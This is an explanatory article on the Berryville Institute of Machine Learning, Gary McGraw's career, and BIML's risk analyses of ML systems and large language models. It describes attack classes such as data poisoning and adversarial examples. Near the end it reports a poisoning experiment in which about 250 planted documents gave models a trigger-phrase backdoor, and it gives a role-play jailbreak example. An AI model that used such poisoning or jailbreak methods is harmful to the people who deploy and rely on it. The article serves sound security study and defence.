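# The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and Gary McGraw's work on machine learning security

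## What BIML is, who runs it and who has paid for it

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small non-profit research group in Berryville, Virginia. The software-security author Gary McGraw founded it with three associates in 2019. BIML works on machine learning security, which means protecting systems that learn from data rather than using machine learning to protect other systems. Its central claim is that engineers must secure AI systems by analysing their design, and that attacking finished systems and patching what breaks will not make them secure.

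McGraw had been making the same argument about ordinary software for more than twenty years, and much of BIML's vocabulary comes from that earlier dispute.

### From penetrate and patch to secure design

In the 1990s, software companies typically dealt with security after release. Someone broke into the product, or the company paid someone to try, and programmers then fixed the hole and waited for the next one. Critics called this "penetrate and patch". This approach finds only the flaws that attackers happen to look for. If the flaw is in the design, such as a program trusting every message it receives, fixing one entry point leaves the others open. McGraw (2026) lists among his publications a 1997 conference paper on why developers should abandon the practice and a one-page 2002 article, "Penetrate and Patch is Bad".

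He had come to the subject more or less by accident. In 1995 he joined Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company later called Cigital, as a research scientist who by his own account knew nothing about security. McGraw and Farrow (2024) recount in *Interview with Gary McGraw* that the company had a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find buffer overflows automatically. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, which may let an attacker overwrite adjacent memory. The researchers first looked for overflows by running programs, then by examining source code without running it. The second method, static analysis, can catch a mistake before the product ships. McGraw traces a later commercial tool, Fortify, to this work.

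But static analysis finds errors in lines of code, and a program can be insecure even when every line does what its author meant. McGraw ran into this with the programming language Java, about whose security he and the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote two books, in 1996 and 1998. He considered Java's designers superb engineers, but they had still got the security wrong. He concluded that there was nowhere they could have learned to do better. He and John Viega wrote *Building Secure Software*, published in 2001, to fill that gap.

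McGraw still saw value in attacking systems. In 2002 he debated Greg Hoglund in the magazine *IEEE Software*, arguing that building secure software beats protecting bad software. Two years later the two of them published a book on how to break code, and in the same year McGraw co-wrote an article titled "Why Attacking Systems Is a Good Idea". Attacks can teach a designer what goes wrong, but McGraw objects to concluding that a system is secure because it survived a given set of them.

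By 2009 enough companies had software-security programmes for Cigital to survey them and produce the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a record of what such programmes do, which a company can use to compare itself with others. McGraw writes on the *Science* page of his personal website that the ninth edition, the last in which he took part, drew on 120 programmes at firms such as Bank of America, Cisco and Johnson & Johnson. He also describes BSIMM there as fast becoming the de facto standard for measuring software security. BSIMM measures how many of its listed practices a firm carries out. A firm with a higher count has a fuller programme. It may well suffer fewer break-ins too, but the count alone does not establish that.

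### Why machine learning looked like the same problem

Cigital grew to about 500 people, and Synopsys, a larger software company, bought it in 2016. By the time McGraw left Synopsys in January 2019, he thought that many people were building with machine learning but few of them were thinking about security. In The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, he said this reminded him of "the software state of the world in the early 1990s". The comparison also gave him some encouragement, because software security had become an industry since around 2000, when he could convince nobody that it was a good idea.

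The comparison fits developers' habits better than the technology. An ordinary program spells out how to do a task. McGraw (2023) gives the example of finding triangles in a picture in his lecture slides, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*. An ordinary program might look for three intersecting line segments. With machine learning, the developer instead supplies a number of triangles and leaves the method to the computer.

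The computer develops its method through training. A learning algorithm runs the examples through a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, compares each result with the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the results are good enough on examples the developer held back for checking. The model is the calculation together with the final numbers. In use, it takes a new input and returns an output, such as a label for a photograph, a decision on a loan, or the next word of a text.

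Because a model learns its method from data, that method may not be the one the developer had in mind. McGraw's slides mention the well-known case of a model that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was in fact responding to snow in the picture. In ordinary software, a programmer would look for the faulty line, but this model consists of a great many numbers, and the fault came from the photographs. Training data can also be exposed through the model. A bank that trains a model on its customers' financial records builds something of those records into it, and McGraw warned in the Parallax interview that an attacker might work backwards from the model to the data. The training data are therefore part of the design, and probably the part a conventional security review would be most likely to miss.

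BIML's chosen tool is architectural risk analysis, which some engineers call a threat model. Before or while engineers build a system, reviewers examine its design component by component and list what could go wrong. They draw the system as a set of parts with information flowing between them. For a learning system, the parts include the raw data, the step that cleans and arranges the data, the learning algorithm and the finished model. The reviewers ask how each part, and each connection between parts, might fail or how someone might interfere with it. They then rank the risks and consider what could control them. BIML (2020) said it was more interested in "design tradeoffs and solid engineering" than in particular bugs.

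BIML credits earlier researchers such as Nicolas Papernot, who applied classic security principles to machine learning, but it considers their work mostly about protecting existing systems and thinks it does not go far enough into design. McGraw avoids the common label "adversarial AI" for a similar reason. He argues that a design can carry a risk even if nobody has thought of exploiting it yet.

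### The founders and the present members

With BIML, McGraw returned to machine learning. He earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1995 under Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who studies analogy and creativity. His dissertation, *Letter Spirit*, was about a program meant to identify the style of a few letters in an invented typeface and design the rest of the alphabet to match. McGraw also published on neural networks, the family of learning systems behind most current AI, and dates his first paper on them to 1989.

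When McGraw retired, he wanted to know what had changed in thirty years, so he and some associates began reading current research. He told Farrow that the people working on deep neural networks turned out to know nothing about security and were "still clueless" in 2024. This is too harsh a description of the literature. McGraw himself said in a 2019 interview that researchers had written a great deal about attacks on learning systems. He made a more defensible complaint in the same interview, that papers on attacks seldom discussed how to fix the design or whether anyone could.

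The name Berryville Institute of Machine Learning is a joke on the Santa Fe Institute, a much better-known research centre in New Mexico. The logo is a cow with a blotch shaped like Clarke County, where Berryville is.

McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett wrote the group's first large report, dated January 2020. Figueroa, a co-founder, had the most direct experience of applied machine learning. According to Lawfare's *Harold Figueroa*, he had directed research on machine intelligence for intelligence applications, and before that had developed software at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology for monitoring the environment through sound. Bonett grew up in Berryville and was working as a security engineer at Verisign, an internet infrastructure company, in 2024. Shepardson also co-wrote the group's introductory article in 2019, but he is not named on the later reports. Katie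 McMahon, who joined in time for the 2024 report, had been a vice president at Shazam, the song-identification service, and had worked on sound recognition and related techniques for about twenty years.

McGraw, Figueroa, McMahon and Bonett also wrote BIML's May 2026 paper, which is the best available guide to the group's current membership. McGraw is BIML's chief executive. In 2024 he said that he was officially retired and that Figueroa worked for BIML full time.

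### Reading papers and publishing reports

BIML meets on Fridays to discuss a few new scientific papers, then adds them to an annotated bibliography on its website with its opinion of each. By 2024 the bibliography held several hundred entries. Because few people will read that many, BIML also recommends five papers for newcomers and revises the selection as the field changes. McGraw has singled out for praise a paper by Shumailov on what happens when new models learn from the output of older ones. The paper fits BIML's outlook well because the damage it describes requires no attacker.

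BIML's reading sometimes leads to a longer piece of work. It published a taxonomy of attacks in May 2019, its analysis of machine learning systems in January 2020, a video series called "BIML in the Barn" in 2021 and 2022, an analysis of large language models in January 2024 and a paper on security measurement in 2026. The reports are free under Creative Commons licences, which let others copy and share them. At least one seems to have required readers to fill in a registration form, because McGraw announces in a post in PulseAugur's *BIML releases free report on AI security* that the form has gone.

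BIML also took on three college and high-school interns in 2021. One of them, a student at the University of South Alabama, received a $2,000 BIML scholarship to compare the university's research interests with BIML's and list possible joint projects (Lynn 2021, *Introducing a BIML University Scholar*).

The *Silver Bullet Security Podcast* reaches a wider audience. McGraw hosted it from 2006 to 2018 as a programme about software security. He turned it towards machine learning with episode 154, in March 2026, arguing that learning systems have architectural flaws "that traditional software security can't touch" (McGraw, 2026). This seems slightly at odds with his older theme that the lessons of software security carry over to machine learning. Presumably he means that the method carries over, but not the particular remedies. The guests that spring were Gadi Evron, Giovanni Vigna and Phil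 Venables.

The work on BIML's results page consists of classification, design analysis and commentary on other people's findings, with no experiments of its own. Cost is part of the reason, at least for the largest models. McGraw put the price of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, at about $63 million, and said that at such prices nobody trains two models just to compare them. But academic researchers run many security experiments on small models, so the choice also reflects what the group thinks is worth doing. Readers who want to know how likely or severe a risk BIML identifies is will generally have to consult the studies it cites.

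### Money and independence

McGraw writes on the *Business* page of his website that BIML is a 501(c)(3) organisation in Virginia. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities, including research and educational bodies, from federal income tax.

BIML's known outside funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It recommended $150,000 for research directed by McGraw, after an investigation by Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey. The money was to support a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning, an exploration of a "hypothesis of representation and machine learning risk", and an architectural risk analysis of machine learning systems.

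Open Philanthropy describes BIML's first taxonomy and its risk analysis as work to come, but a grants database dates the award to January 2021, about twenty months after BIML published the taxonomy and a year after it published the risk analysis. The database may record a later step than the decision to make the grant. Or Open Philanthropy may have adopted BIML's standing description of its research, which McGraw was still using in almost the same words in his slides of July 2023. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

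McGraw calls BIML completely independent, and the terms of this grant are consistent with that, but he has commercial interests in the same field. He advises Starseer, a company that builds tools for observing the inside of neural networks, and has invested in Protopia AI, which sells data protection for AI systems. From 2020 to 2024 he chaired the technical advisory board of Irius Risk, whose threat-modelling product uses BIML's 2020 list of risks. He cites that product as evidence of the list's influence, though adoption by a company with no tie to him would be stronger evidence. He also told IEEE, the engineers' professional association, that he expected BIML's line of work to become commercially viable. Readers can check the reasoning in BIML's public reports, so these ties matter more for judging its reach than its analysis.

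The project on representation has produced the least of the three in the grant. It concerns how a trained network holds what it has learned. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many of the network's units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. If researchers understood these patterns, they might be able to locate a confidential record or a harmful association in a network, and so tell which risks a given design carries. McGraw told Farrow in March 2024 that the field badly needed a science of representation and that BIML had been working on ideas about it, including how sparse or local the patterns are, but that "we haven't got anything we're willing to stand behind yet". His website describes the research as continuing, based on a "working theory of distributed representation". His publication list of July 2026 contains no BIML paper devoted to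 that theory.

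## The 2020 risk analysis of machine learning systems

McGraw and his co-authors announced two BIML projects, a risk analysis and work on representation, in "Security Engineering for Machine Learning", a four-page article in the August 2019 issue of *IEEE Computer*. They published the risk analysis five months later, and it has produced more than the work on representation has.

McGraw and his co-authors worried that organisations were adopting machine learning haphazardly, partly because of hype, and wanted engineers to deal with security during design. Their best argument is that good test results don't show that a model is secure. Test examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so a good score suggests that the model has not merely memorised its training examples. But it does not guarantee good performance on other kinds of input, which an attacker can choose.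 They concluded that designers need to understand how a system represents every input it might receive. This is a lot to ask, since even a small photograph can vary in more ways than anyone could check.

BIML suggested two partial remedies. A system could score how typical each item is of the training data. During training, the score would flag odd items that might distort the model, and in use it would warn when an input was unfamiliar. A system could also remove variation irrelevant to its task, such as faint noise in a photograph, before the data reaches the model. Under the heading "Wild speculation", BIML compared this to human hearing, which ignores frequencies outside a certain range. BIML later conceded that attackers can target filters too.

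### Six kinds of attack

The same article sorts attacks on learning systems into six types. The attacker either manipulates the system's behaviour or extracts secret information from it, and does so by targeting the training data, the input to the finished model, or the model itself.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An attacker publishes false figures, and a financial forecasting model learns from them | An attacker questions a model to find out whether its training data included a certain person's record |
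| Input | An attacker alters a stop sign so that a model takes it for a speed limit sign | An attacker infers details of a patient's medical record from the drug dose a model recommends |
| Model | An attacker publishes a free model with hidden behaviour, and others build on it | An attacker sends a commercial model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy |

Unlike a manipulated input, which affects only the model's answer to that input, poisoned training data affect how the model treats later inputs. The distinction is less clear when a system keeps learning in use, because its inputs can also serve as training data. In 2016, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and hostile users taught it to produce bigoted messages.

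BIML compared its grid with a 2019 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues). The draft classifies defences and consequences as well as attacks, and divides attacks by target, technique and how much the attacker knows. BIML found it useful for navigating the research literature but considered its own grid simpler and better suited to engineers. Because it is simpler, the grid does not distinguish attacks that require a copy of the model from those that require only a user account, which are much easier to carry out.

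The two groups disagreed more deeply about scope. Tabassi and colleagues followed the literature they were summarising and left out design flaws and biased data unless an adversary was involved. BIML wanted to include both, which required a list of risks as well as a list of attacks.

### Nine components, with Google's translator as the example

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divide a generic learning system into nine components, including both processes and things. They reason that a risk to the generic system will almost certainly apply to any specific one, so an engineer can start from their list, match the components to a real design and look for what is missing.

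They illustrate the matching with the neural network that Google introduced for Google Translate in 2016. The table below follows their example and fills in some details from Google's paper, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The last column counts the risks printed under each component.

| Component | In Google's translator | One of the risks | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Text in two languages | The system's own output returns as training data | 13 |
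| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences and splitting words into shorter pieces | Conversion strips accents from Spanish | 8 |
| Datasets | Separate sets for training, tuning and testing | Data poisoning | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | Training one network to read a sentence and another to write the translation | Blind spots that an attacker can exploit | 11 |
| Evaluation | BLEU, an automatic score of similarity to human translations | Test data unlike real use | 7 |
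| Inputs | Sentences to translate | Adversarial examples | 5 |
| Model | The trained network | Hidden behaviour in a reused model | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | The procedure that uses the model to choose a translation | Someone changes its settings after testing | 6 |
| Outputs | Translated sentences | Someone alters the answer on its way to the user | 7 |

Another ten risks apply to the system as a whole. For example, a bank might treat a model's uncertain prediction about a customer as fact and base other decisions on it.

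Google's published results show that some of these entries describe real weaknesses. During inference, the translator kept several candidate translations and ranked them using a formula with two adjustable numbers. One corrected for sentence length and the other penalised leaving source words untranslated. On one English-to-French test, changing only those two numbers varied the BLEU score from 27.2 to 31.4. An attacker with access to these settings could therefore degrade the translations without altering the model or its data.

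Google put the network through a second stage of training to raise its BLEU score, which rose from 40.35 to 41.16 for a group of eight models working together. Human raters, using a scale from 0 to 6, gave the translations 4.46 before this stage and 4.44 after it. They judged only 500 examples, so they could have missed a small improvement. Still, McGraw and colleagues list this kind of gap between a formal measure and actual quality among the risks in evaluation.

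BIML's matching contains two apparent mistakes. It gives Wikipedia and news sites as sources of the training data, but Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* mentions them as sources of sentences for human evaluation. BIML also says that training continues until scores on the test set settle, but Google used a separate development set for this and kept the test set for the end. The second mistake matters more, because developers who tune a model on its test set can no longer rely on its test results. Neither mistake affects the general list, but they show that the matching takes more care than the "straightforward exercise" BIML describes.

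### Following one risk to a control

BIML calls the first risk in the table "looping". For example, if a website publishes a machine translation and the translator's developers later collect that page as an example of human work, the next version of the translator learns the earlier version's errors. McGraw and colleagues say in one place that this is rumoured to have happened to Google Translate, and in another that it did happen. They recommend looking for loops in the data and avoiding them, and warn that loops can arise unnoticed when the training data and the output are both public.

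Engineers need a way to find the loops, and Google researchers had worked on one nine years earlier. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) collected web pages that appeared to be translations of each other and checked their source code for automatic translation tools. Pages with these tools made up 50.6% of the material pairing English with Tagalog, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician, the three highest shares. These figures suggest that the risk is real, though they do not show how much of this text Google had trained on.

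Venugopal and colleagues had the translator mark its own output. The system produced 100 possible translations of each sentence. A secret function turned each candidate into a string of ones and zeros, and the system favoured candidates with more ones, provided translation quality did not fall much. Over a whole document, this leaves a surplus of ones that a reader cannot see.

To check a document, the developers apply the same function and count the ones. In ordinary text, each bit is about equally likely to be a one or a zero, so the chance of getting at least x ones among n bits is the sum of C(n, i) / 2ⁿ for every i from x to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. With 60 ones among 100 bits, the chance is about 2.8%. The researchers treated a document as marked if this chance was below 5%, and developers could leave marked documents out of the training data.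 At that threshold, they would also discard about one ordinary document in twenty, and they would miss translations made by other companies' systems.

This control is much more specific than BIML's and is also a design decision, since the developers have to build the mark in before they release any translations. BIML discussed looping again in its 2024 analysis, calling it recursive pollution.

### The top ten

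From the full list, McGraw and colleagues chose the ten risks they considered most important:

1. Adversarial examples: an attacker changes an input, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.
2. Data poisoning: an attacker alters the training data so that the model misbehaves.
3. Online system manipulation: an attacker gradually misleads a system that keeps learning while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: a fault or hidden behaviour in a ready-made model passes into systems that others build on it.
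5. Data confidentiality: someone recovers private training data from the finished model.
6. Data trustworthiness: the data come from an unreliable or unsuitable source.
7. Reproducibility: developers report results so poorly that nobody can repeat them, and users trust the system too much.
8. Overfitting: the model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.
9. Encoding integrity: the way engineers prepare the data distorts them or leaves in a misleading clue.
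10. Output integrity: an attacker changes the model's answer before it reaches the user.

McGraw and colleagues explain that some of the ten risks involve an attacker and others are design flaws. They don't sort them one by one, but their descriptions make most of the classifications clear. Adversarial examples, data poisoning, online manipulation, the extraction of confidential data and tampering with output all require an attacker, while overfitting, poor reproducibility and bad encoding can occur without one. For instance, if all the dog photographs in a training set are sharp stock images and the cat photographs come from Facebook, the model may learn to recognise image quality. Problems with transfer learning and data trustworthiness can arise with or without an attacker. Someone may have sabotaged a ready-made model, for example, or the model may not suit its new task.

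BIML treats poor reproducibility as a security problem because, it argues, no unreliable system can be secure. Overfitting gives this argument some support. McGraw and colleagues point out that overfitted models are easy to attack, since a small step away from a training example may be enough to cause an error. The argument is weaker for reproducibility. Someone who cannot repeat a result has good reason to distrust it, but the failure does not help an attacker decide where to strike. If every kind of sloppy engineering counts as a security risk, a security team will find it harder to decide what to do first.

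The ranking does not help much with that decision, because McGraw and colleagues give no criterion for ranking the risks. They put adversarial examples first while complaining that these get so much attention that other risks are overlooked.

The list also covers risks more fully than remedies. Only 18 of the entries have a control listed under their own label, including just two of the top ten, online manipulation and data confidentiality. General advice covers some of the others. For example, checking data for outliers may catch clumsy poisoning. In Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, McGraw acknowledged that the work mainly identified risks, which he considered "more than half the battle".

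### Old principles and the confidence-score dilemma

The second part of the report is less specific about remedies but probably more useful to a designer facing a new problem. It adapts ten principles from McGraw and Viega's *Building Secure Software*, which drew on a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The principles include giving each part of a system only the access it needs, keeping the design simple, and using several layers of defence in case one fails.

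Machine learning makes some of these principles difficult to apply. Even if engineers follow the rule about access by cutting a finished model off from its training data, an attacker may still be able to recover some of those data through the model. Simplicity is even harder to achieve because large models depend on more data than anyone can read.

The principle "fail securely" means that engineers should expect every system to fail sometimes and make sure that failure does not expose it to attack. An image classifier usually fails by giving a wrong answer. A natural precaution is to give a confidence score with each answer, so that a user who sees "cat, 55%" knows to check.

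An attacker can also use the model's confidence score. Someone who wants the model to classify a cat as a tank can change a few pixels, check whether its confidence in "cat" falls, keep the change if it does, and repeat. Scores and errors collected over many queries may also help reveal whose records were in the training data. If the engineers hide the score, attackers learn less from each attempt, but honest users can no longer tell a reliable answer from a guess and, McGraw and colleagues warn, may use the system "idiotically".

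The 2020 risk analysis advises engineers to withhold low-confidence answers from untrusted users, and to decide what else to reveal based on how sensitive the predictions are and how far they trust the user. A hospital might show confidence scores to its own doctors but not to the public. Engineers still have to weigh usefulness against security, but they do so deliberately and can do it before anyone has attacked the system. Testing could show that the scores help attackers, but not how much the doctors need them.

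### What the number of risks means

BIML counts 78 risks, but version 1.0 of the report seems to contain 79, with 69 across the nine components and ten for the system as a whole. The counts differ because two different inference algorithm risks, one about settings and one about confidence scores, were both mistakenly numbered 3. McGraw counted five inference risks in his February 2021 slides, but the report prints six.

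In mid-2020 McGraw wrote in Dark Reading's *Expert Insights* that the data used to train, test and operate a machine learning system account for "60% or more" of its security risk. The algorithms, source code and other technical parts make up the rest. He presented this as his own view and gave no calculation. The reasoning behind it is sensible enough. A model learns its behaviour from data, much of which may come from public sources, and an attacker can corrupt those sources without breaking into the system.

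Counting the listed risks can neither confirm nor refute McGraw's figure, because a count treats every risk as equally serious. The three data components have 28 of the 79 entries, or 35%. Adding the five for inputs, since McGraw included the data a system operates on, brings the share to 42%. But suppose that nine risks each cost a company an average of $1,000 a year and a tenth, data poisoning, costs $91,000. Data poisoning is then one risk in ten but accounts for 91% of the expected loss.

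The count also depends on how BIML divided the risks. Looping appears under raw data, inputs and outputs, and insecure storage appears under both raw data and datasets. Merging these duplicates would lower the count without making any system safer.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed three questions for assessing risk, as cited in *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats*: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. BIML answers the first at length but gives no likelihoods and does not measure severity. SAFECode (2017), an industry group for software security, distinguishes methods that only identify threats from those that also rate their likelihood and impact. BIML's risk analysis is closer to the first kind, despite its name.

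Leaving out figures is defensible, because a generic system has no particular owner, enemies or money at stake, so any figures would be invented. Tabassi and colleagues declined to give numbers for much the same reason, as they expected risk to depend heavily on where an organisation used the model. But an engineer with a real system has to set priorities, and BIML offers no procedure for rating the risks on its list. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft had already written a guide to help decide which machine learning security problems to deal with first.

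BIML also has not published a trial comparing the safety of systems built by teams with and without the list. Teachers took up the list quickly. Kang's *Security*, a set of university lecture slides, made BIML's June 2020 article on the top ten required reading. This is evidence that people found the material clear, but not that it prevents attacks.

### Adam Shostack's review

Adam Shostack, a threat modelling consultant, agreed with BIML's starting point. In a January 2020 post about Microsoft's work, *Threat Modeling Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote that automated testing and code analysis alone could not secure AI systems. He also noted that Microsoft had put 11 attacks and 6 other failures into a single framework, so Microsoft, like BIML, considered failures not caused by attackers.

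By the end of February, Adam Shostack had reviewed BIML's report in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step towards systematic analysis and praised its careful treatment of the principles. Most of his criticisms were about using the list. He could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". Some entries described what an attacker might do, others what might break, and others consequences such as legal trouble. He also noted that BIML had examined the components but not the flows of data between them. He thought including the flows would have reduced the overlap but increased repetition.

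Shostack was also unsure when people were supposed to use the list. Many engineers use STRIDE, a set of six prompts such as "tampering" and "denial of service", to think through a design in a meeting. Seventy-eight risks are too many for that. He wondered whether BIML intended a series of meetings among senior engineers, and concluded that the report was an analysis that someone could turn into a tool. He expected it to work better for specialists in machine learning security than for ordinary developers or security staff, and pointed out that someone could test this.

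He mistakenly thought that the report did not connect the top ten risks to the longer list, but he corrected this. He also counted the ten system-wide risks separately from the 78, though BIML's total includes them. The confusion is understandable, since even the abstract of *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020) ties all 78 to the nine components.

Shostack had complained that the lists needed names and called the long one the "BIML-78". BIML's clearest response was to adopt this name, which it now uses on its website. It does not seem to have reorganised the list to meet his other points. In July 2023 McGraw was still presenting the same number of risks for each component as in 2021.

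## The 2024 analysis of large language models and the call for disclosure

In its 2020 analysis, BIML largely assumed that engineers could examine every part of their learning system. But by 2024 many companies were building on foundation models, large general models that other organisations had trained. Most were large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On 24 January 2024 BIML published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, which adapts its earlier list of risks to this situation and identifies 81.

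BIML kept the nine components from 2020 but found that customers could no longer see into four of them: dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. It calls these four the black box. In Decipher's *Q&A*, McGraw said that the vendor has already decided what to train on, how to divide the data and when the model is good enough, and that customers accept those decisions along with the model.

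BIML places 23 of the 81 risks inside the black box, whose four components had 33 entries in the 2020 list. Application builders can do something about the other 58, for example by checking inputs or limiting what the application does with an answer, but they can do little about these 23 except choose a different model. They also have little to base that choice on. The blog post *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (jmason.ie, 2024) quotes BIML's complaint that there are "no useful metrics" for comparing models. McGraw told TechTarget that training a model further on a company's own data only hides the original risks more deeply, and that open models carry them too.

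### What a label might contain

BIML proposes that regulators require vendors to disclose what is inside their models. For each of the 23 risks, BIML's report suggests how regulators could manage the risk or at least expose it. In their interview, McGraw and Farrow compared this disclosure to the label on a can of food.

A label might help customers deal with data debt, which BIML ranks second among all 81 risks. Vendors collect more text than anyone can check, so their models learn from false and abusive material. McGraw wants vendors to list their sources, and gave Reddit and the forum 4chan as examples that customers might question. A company making a homework helper for children could then test for the effects of 4chan or choose another model. It would also need to know how the vendor had cleaned the data, because the company could not tell from a list of sources which posts had been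 removed.

A similar problem arises in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which people show the model what good answers look like. A clinic that uses the model cannot tell whether doctors or untrained contractors judged the medical answers. McGraw's label would explain how the vendor fine-tuned the model.

The same reasoning applies to evaluation. If test questions also appear in the training text, a high score may reflect memorization. A vendor could disclose how much the two overlap and how it checked. Disclosing this would make it easier to compare models.

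### Predicting text and reasoning

McGraw told Farrow that LLMs do not understand, reason or think, and that there is "no possibility of thought or concepts". McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) wrote in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* that an LLM "can predict anything but knows nothing".

This is a fair description of the first stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability. In use, the system picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, which is why the same question can get different answers. McGraw's phrase "bag of words predictor" is misleading, though, because "bag of words" normally means a method that ignores word order, and LLMs rely heavily on order.

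But the way developers train a model does not determine what it can learn to do. A model that has to predict the last line of an unfamiliar calculation will do better if it can carry out the calculation. Developers have since also trained models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, which is different from training them to imitate likely text.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The model could not have copied the disproof from its training text, because nobody had found one. If the word "reasoning" is reserved for what humans do, it is little help in deciding which tasks to give a model. McGraw's remark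 about concepts also fits poorly with BIML's own research on representation, which is about how networks hold concepts.

Most of BIML's leading risks survive without the premise. The table covers seven of its top ten.

| Risk | Example | Does it depend on LLMs being unable to reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive pollution (ranked first) | A model's errors end up in the training data of later models | Partly, since better models make fewer errors |
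| Data debt (ranked second) | A vendor trains on more text than it can check | No |
| Improper use | A hospital uses a word predictor for medicine | Largely |
| Prompt manipulation | A chatbot refuses a request, then complies when told to pretend to be another chatbot | No |
| Poison in the data | Someone plants harmful text where vendors will collect it | No |
| Data ownership | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work | No |
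| Encoding integrity | The way a system splits up and represents text distorts it | No |

The risk of improper use changes the most. McGraw and Farrow agreed that LLMs were unsuitable for medicine because medicine is not about predicting words. If a model can work through a medical problem, that argument no longer rules it out. A hospital then needs to know how often the model gets the particular task wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

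The evidence on poisoning has become stronger since 2024. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when prompted with a trigger phrase. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment does not show that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant. Still, it supports BIML's emphasis on data.

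### Recursive pollution

BIML's first-ranked risk in 2024 developed from one it called "looping" in 2020, when McGraw and his colleagues were concerned about a model taking in its own output, as in the Google Translate story. The 2024 version is broader because an LLM's mistakes appear on the web, where any company may collect them to train its next model. McGraw compares this to the feedback from a guitar held too close to an amplifier. Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* quotes the report's warning that such systems "should not eat their own output".

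McGraw bases much of this on the work of Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who called the effect "model collapse". They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write continuations of that text, trained the next generation on the results, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about 14th-century architecture produced a list of jackrabbit types, according to Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. In another version, the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, and the model got only slightly worse.

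Rare cases can disappear from the data when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose a hospital has 100 patient notes, one of which describes a rare disease. A model learns that the disease makes up 1% of cases and writes 100 new notes, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new notes mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the next model cannot learn about it. Otherwise, there is a similar risk in the next round. The chance that the disease has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. If it is still present after ten rounds, it usually appears in more than 1% of the notes.

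In the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*, Nicolas Papernot, one of Shumailov's co-authors, describes model collapse as listening only to the majority and forgetting what people said less often. McGraw thinks the details experts argue about, in medicine for instance, will be lost first.

BIML combines this loss of variety with a different problem, the spread of false statements. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a wrong date can pass from one model to the next without any loss of variety. Shumailov's experiment is good evidence for the loss of variety, but much weaker evidence of how far false statements will spread.

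The main reply is that developers do not normally throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens when synthetic data replaces real data and when it is added to real data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If developers keep everything and add an equal batch each time, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model (π²/6, the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

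In the hospital example, adding nine batches of 100 notes to the original 100 leaves the real note about the rare disease in place. At worst, it is one note in 1,000 instead of one in 100, which makes the disease harder to learn about. The web is closer to this case than to Shumailov's first experiment, though machine-written text may grow much faster than human writing.

Developers also train on model output deliberately. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* reports that such data is central to some of the best-performing models, including Meta's Llama. *AI Cannibalism*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that training on older models' output is common and does not seem especially harmful. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) tested the practice with more than 1,000 models in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and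 two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns expected from model collapse. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it cannot rule out damage that builds up over many rounds.

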